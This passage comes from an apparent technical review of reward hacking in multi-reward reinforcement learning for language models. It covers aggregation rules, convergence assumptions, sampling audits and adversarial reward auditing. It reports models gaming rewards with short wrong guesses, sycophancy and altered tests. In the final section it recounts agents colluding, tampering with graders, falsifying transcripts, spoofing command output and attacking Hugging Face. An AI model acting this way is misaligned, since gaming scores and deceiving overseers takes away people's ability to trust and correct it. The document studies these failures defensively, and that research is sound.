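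On real problems, the minimum can favour guessing. The 4B model initially gave a short correct answer 0.3% of the time, while a policy that only wrote short guesses was right about 20% of the time. For a model that hasn't learned to solve problems briefly, guessing is the easiest way to earn both points at once. In the negative-answer setting, the rule can give a positive score only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Every response to the other problems scores zero, so nothing discourages the model from answering them with a negative number. The smaller model stalled at 38.7%, and the larger one came to give negative answers 76% of the time.

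### Does separate normalisation help?

Ichihara et al. and Liu et al. both recommend normalising each reward component separately, and both report better results than with plain GRPO. In the mathematics runs above, Ichihara et al.'s method, MO-GRPO, ended within about two points of equal weights in every column. The three papers used different tasks and defined success differently.

Ichihara and colleagues mainly address mismatched reward scales, as in the Japanese translation runs described earlier. When they trained a Llama model to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under plain GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. In another test, scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand, worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that having a reasonable scale is what matters. Li and colleagues use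 yes-or-no rewards, which already share a scale, so MO-GRPO has less to correct in their experiments.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested two conflicting rewards, a preference model that tends to score long answers higher and a score for staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which they consider the best behaviour when both rewards matter. On mathematics problems that the model can't yet solve, an unchanged correctness score would be a failure. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when one objective should have priority, such as safety over style.

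The GDPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, which rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, are much closer to the brevity setting. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, and under GRPO it fell again after about 400 steps.

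On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for all three models but never quite matched the model before training:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Liu and colleagues also found weights unreliable. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the share of overlong responses, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They recommend gating the length reward, so that a response earns it only when the answer is correct. The sum of the gated length reward and the correctness reward is twice the TAG reward with λ = 1, so the two rules are equivalent under GRPO. On the 7B model, the gate raised AIME accuracy to 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with GDPO, and the GDPO result was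 the only one above the untrained model. The gate seems to work well with GDPO's separate normalisation.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested GDPO independently, with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Under plain GRPO with equal weights, the total reward of a Qwen3-4B model rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while its accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% at the end. Under GDPO with equal weights, it fell only to 52.5%.

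Their own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. A component gains weight if its average score is lower than the others', if its scores vary a lot relative to their average, or if it has stopped improving. For example, if three yes-or-no components have constant averages of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length, the default settings give accuracy a weight of 2.73 and the other two about 0.14 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length then beats a wrong answer that satisfies both, by 2.73 to 0.27. Under equal weights, the correct answer would lose by 1 to 2.

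AMRP reached 60.7% with GRPO and 57.2% with GDPO. But in groups without a correct answer, GRPO's normalisation cancels any reduction applied equally to the format and length weights. This cancellation may matter less for a model that already solves more than half its problems. Adjusting the weights also helped General Preference Reinforcement Learning, whose results declined in later epochs without its controller.

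AMRP's higher accuracy came with lower scores on the other two components. Average format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% under equal weights, and the length score fell by a similar amount. The plain average of all three scores was 66.8 with AMRP and 75.4 with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues judge the runs by accuracy, which is sensible for mathematics, but a designer who valued the three components equally would prefer the run they describe as hacked. The damage from equal weights also depended on the model. A DeepSeek-Math model trained with equal weights improved from 8.5% to 15.9% accuracy, and AMRP raised that only slightly, to 18.6%.

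Differences in how hard the problems were for each model could explain much of the remaining disagreement about separate normalisation. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 94% of problems on the MATH benchmark, and 74% of its responses were within the 4,000-token limit, which leaves room to reason. Once every response in a group is within the limit, the length reward is the same for all of them, and only correctness affects the advantages. The models that Li and colleagues trained rarely solved a problem at first, and almost never in under 200 tokens. By the time their responses had shrunk to nine-token guesses, they had stopped producing the longer solutions they could have learned from.

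Numerical results for the two-component model fit this explanation. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which component a response satisfied as well as on the total. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, guessing displaces solving whenever compatibility is below 0.18, even if the policy almost always solves at the start. Above 0.18, the outcome depends on the starting policy. At a compatibility of 0.2, solving wins from the 50–5–45 start used earlier, but guessing wins from a start of 30% useless, 20% guessing and 50% solving. When ρ is 0.75 or lower, solving can't persist at any compatibility up to 0.6. So separate normalisation can protect correctness on problems the model usually solves, but it offers little protection on hard ones.

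The papers also use different baselines. Liu and colleagues mainly compare GDPO with GRPO on the same combined reward, and GDPO clearly helps in that comparison. Li and colleagues compare every rule with training on correctness alone, which shows how much the auxiliary reward reduces correctness. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues include such a run in their main mathematics results, so it is harder to judge how much adding the length reward reduces correctness.

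### How far the convergence theorem reaches

Theorem 2 applies to two yes-or-no components on a single prompt. In an experiment with three components (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the two Qwen3 models trained with TAG reached 82% and 90% of the accuracy they achieved when trained on correctness alone. With equal weights, both models' accuracy was below 2%. This result is encouraging, but no theorem covers the three-component case. A continuous component, such as a translation score, also has no obvious threshold for opening the gate.

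The policy in the theorem is a list of three probabilities, and each action's chances of success stay fixed. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit rewarded on one problem can spread to others. This may be why 39% of the 1.7B model's responses under TAG were short and wrong, although the rule never rewarded them. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ changed from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% when only correctness was rewarded.

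The theorem also sets no limit on how long training takes. Li and colleagues give an example with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95 in which the policy needs 1.2 million updates before it chooses solving 99% of the time. Their training runs lasted 500 steps. The step sizes differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but convergence in the limit gives little information about where a run of fixed length will stop.

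The theorem's most important assumption is that the anchor is the component the designer wants to protect. If the election picks brevity instead, with η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, guessing earns 0.55 and solving 0.10, so the gate favours guessing more strongly than equal weights did. In the model, the election picks whichever behaviour was more common in the original policy, so it chooses correctly if the policy starts with 5% guessing and 45% solving, but wrongly if it starts with 60% guessing and 10% solving. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A correctness checker with a loophole could also win the election, and TAG would then reward every response that exploited the loophole.

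## Can the assumptions be checked?

Li and colleagues use an indirect test to choose their anchor because nobody can compute the true reward during training. Most of the other guarantees also depend on something that developers can't measure directly.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can developers check them without the true reward? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single-component exploiter gets a lower advantage than a balanced response | Its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain | Yes, for any two responses in a group | An exploit with a bigger gain or smaller losses |
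| No change of policy in a large policy set raises the proxy and lowers the true reward | The proxy ranks policies as the true reward does, which for weighted sums requires proportional weights and a complete list of components | No | Almost any error in the weights, or an omitted quality |
| Safety components always outweigh the task reward | Bounded scores, wide gaps between weights, and components that are accurate on every history | The bounds and gaps, yes; the accuracy, no | One action that a safety component misclassifies |
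| Wrong weights cost no more than a stated amount | A complete list of components, the range of each, and a limit on the weight errors | Only the ranges, and only roughly | A missing component or an underestimated range |
| The true reward falls by no more than an amount that depends on χ² | A known correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour | χ², approximately; the correlation, no | An overestimated correlation, or behaviour the reference policy never shows |
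| Early stopping prevents a fall in true reward | A limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | The proxy's rate of progress, yes; the angle, no | An underestimated angle |
| A repaired reward gives a policy no worse than the reference policy | People compare every pair of examples correctly, and training finds the optimum | Whether the comparisons are complete, yes; whether they are correct, no | A mistaken judgement, or a policy nobody compared |
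| Gated training converges on the primary component | One prompt, two yes-or-no components with fixed chances of success, and the right anchor | The outcomes, yes; the choice of anchor, no | A loophole in the anchor |

### What training logs can settle

Developers can log the component scores, the weights, and each group's averages and standard deviations, then check any condition that involves only these quantities. For example, they could count how often the inequality in Umer and colleagues' proposition holds. They can also estimate a component's range by training one policy to maximise it and another to minimise it, although a stronger optimiser may find a wider range.

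The logs can't show whether conditions on the true reward hold. Suppose two designers train the same model on the sum of correctness and brevity. The first wants only that sum, and the second also wants clear explanations. Their logs would be identical, but the proxy is perfect for the first designer and hackable for the second. The alignment gap in Wang and Huang's model can't be inferred from behaviour alone either, because that would require knowing the true weights.

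People can supply some of the missing information by judging samples. If they rate 1,000 responses from the reference policy and the scores are roughly normal, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01. They can also test whether the list of components is complete by comparing pairs of responses with identical component scores. If they consistently prefer one response to the other, the reward omits something they care about. But this test can't reveal an omitted quality that is equally high in every sampled response and only starts to fall during training.

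A sample can also miss rare, large errors. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, except that one response in 100,000 gets an extra 1,000 points by mistake. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing none of these errors, so the measured correlation would probably be about 0.8. The actual correlation is 0.24, because the errors raise the proxy's variance from 1 to about 11.

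*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses proxies that equal the goal plus an error, the same setup Kwa and colleagues used to study KL penalties. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. The paper also argues that testing before deployment can fail to reveal this.

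### A sampling audit

A simpler audit estimates only how often the reference policy gives a bad response. Suppose people read 1,000 random responses and find no bad ones. If the true rate of bad responses were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3%.

Best-of-50 sampling can return a bad response only if at least one of the 50 is bad. Whatever the proxy, sampling this way multiplies the probability of any type of response by at most 50, so a 0.3% bound on the bad rate becomes 15%. (The exact calculation, 1 − 0.997^50, gives 14%.) The worst case occurs when the proxy scores every bad response above every good one. To keep the bound after sampling below 1%, people would have to read about 15,000 responses without finding a bad one.

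The readers in the audit must be able to recognise bad responses, though nobody has to write down the true reward. If they miss 40% of bad responses, the two bounds rise to 0.5% and 25%. The prompts must also resemble those the system will receive later.

Reinforcement learning has no such bound unless something limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Even if each update could raise a response's probability by at most 20%, 32 updates could raise it from 0.3% to 100%.

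A KL limit helps less than one might expect because it restricts the average logarithm of the ratio, not the largest ratio. Best-of-50 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 2.9 from the reference policy. Another policy with a divergence of 2.9 could give bad responses 62% of the time, and one with a divergence of 5.8 could give only bad responses. A limit on χ², the distance used in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, is stricter. At χ² = 4, at most about 11% of responses can be bad.

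Developers can avoid these multiplications by sampling from the trained policy itself. A clean sample of 1,000 then gives a bound of 0.3% for that policy, but they must repeat the audit after further training.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. Each violates a different assumption behind the guarantees.

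In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. Unhackability on a large policy set requires an exact proxy, so the noise violates its assumptions, but the correlation bound allows for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores accordingly.

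Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. The designer may have fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary data, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Among mathematics solutions of 300 to 500 tokens, shorter ones might well be better because they ramble less, but a nine-token response has no room for reasoning. Extremal Goodhart violates the assumption that a relationship measured on the reference policy still holds for the optimised one. A sample from the reference policy contains few or none of these extreme cases.

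Even a correlation that holds throughout the sample may break when a policy acts on the proxy directly, a failure called causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. If the reward model learns to score length, the policy trained on it produces longer answers that are no more informative. This violates the assumption that raising a component's score also raises the quality it is meant to measure. Developers can test that assumption with an experiment, but not by collecting more ordinary answers. They could pad some answers without adding information, then check whether the component's score rises and whether people like the padded answers any better.

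In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals chooses its behaviour with the metric in mind. The traditional example is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Such behaviour violates the assumption that the agent leaves the scoring process alone, and past samples may not predict it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to capture this effect, because its models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. It warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

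Manheim and Garrabrant model a single metric and say in a footnote that using several follows "similar dynamics". With several components, different mechanisms can operate at once. For example, a correctness checker might have a loophole while a length score is just noisy.

### Searching for exploits

Instead of waiting for training to find an exploit, developers can train a model to look for one. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

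reward + λ × log A − a KL penalty,

so it gains by finding high-scoring responses that the Auditor accepts.

Beigi and colleagues train the Auditor on examples of exploits, which they select from the Hacker's responses. An exploit must score higher than the answer people preferred. In the reward model's activations, the direction from the rejected answer to the exploit must also differ from the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. This second condition excludes responses that score well for the usual reasons.

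The second stage trains an ordinary policy on the reward multiplied by A^γ. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps 4%. (The formula assumes that rewards are positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.)

The experiments covered three known exploits. In the sycophancy task, the model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees. In the code task, it hard-codes the expected outputs or changes the tests. The third exploit is excessive length. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

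| Training method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

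Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2025, searches for responses on which several reward models disagree and retrains on them, so like an ensemble it misses errors the models share. Retraining on the Hacker's responses worked better than Adv-RM in all three tasks, and the gate worked better still. The gate had little effect on usefulness. The helpfulness score was 78.6 with the gate and 79.2 without it, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the gated model still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as the model before reinforcement learning.

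Beigi and colleagues then tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. Depending on the task, the Auditor misjudged between 4% and 9% of each kind. It did less well on another measure, the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, which was 0.82 on average. The reported error rates would imply a probability of at least 0.88, so the two results presumably come from different test sets.

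Detection also transferred poorly between some tasks. Auditors trained on sycophancy separated genuine from exploitative code with a probability of only 0.58, and those trained on length with a probability of 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. A developer who audits the style component of a reward therefore learns little about its unit tests.

The Auditor stays fixed during the second stage. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. However, like the Hacker, the gated policy is rewarded for raising the Auditor's estimate, because the logarithm of its reward is log R + γ × log A, where R is the original reward and A is that estimate. The Auditor's output is in effect another reward component, which the aggregation rule multiplies by the first, and a longer or stronger training run might find responses that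 the Auditor misjudges.

If a search finds a new policy, and people confirm that it has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the old one, the pair of rewards is hackable on any policy set that contains both policies. A failed search shows only that one searcher, with its starting model and budget, didn't find an exploit. Suppose the starting model produces a certain exploit once in 10 million responses, and nothing similar earns enough reward to lead the searcher towards it. A search of 1 million responses then has a 90% chance of missing the exploit, but a training run that samples 100 million will almost certainly encounter it and then reinforce it.

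The Hacker's KL penalty also keeps it near the starting model, so it is less likely to find exploits far from that model. Even when it finds an exploit, somebody has to recognise it. Beigi and colleagues measured three failures that researchers already knew about, and they acknowledge that their method may miss faults that come from the preference data.

### When the policy changes the scorer

All the proofs assume that each component is a fixed function of what the system does. Wang and colleagues describe four levels of reward hacking, the most advanced of which breaks this assumption. At the first three levels, the system can exaggerate surface features such as length, fabricate the reasoning behind an answer, or exploit a judge's biases. At the fourth, it alters the tests, logs or tools that the scorer uses to observe its work, so the recorded score is no longer the component in the proof.

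A proof could still formally apply if its model included the scorer in the environment and tampering among the actions. But the policy set would then include policies that tamper, whose scores might be unrelated to the true reward.

An incident in July 2026 shows how far agents may go to influence a scorer. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, examines what happened next.

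OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared software repository. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to fool that check too.

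The agents tried replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with the grading and falsifying their own transcripts. Some deliberately risked failing their tasks to gather information about the scorer for the other agents. The agents also developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they analysed. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents found no general way past the imagined check during the period studied.

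About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive seems to have been to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the solutions, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the investigation, lists finding solutions among the agents' less common reasons.

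The incident shows that agents may respond to an additional check by trying to fake the evidence for it, at least when they can't complete the task honestly. But it took place during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that tampering raised a reward in training. Wijk and colleagues could also have missed more sophisticated falsification, because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

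Developers can check for tampering without knowing the true reward by recomputing a random sample of scores on a separate, clean machine. If 1,000 recomputed scores all match, the share of altered scores is probably below 0.3%, by the same calculation as in the sampling audit. But this only works if the inputs to the scorer are genuine. In one of the July transcripts, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Rescoring this transcript would use the same false output, so the developer would have to rerun the command to discover the mismatch.
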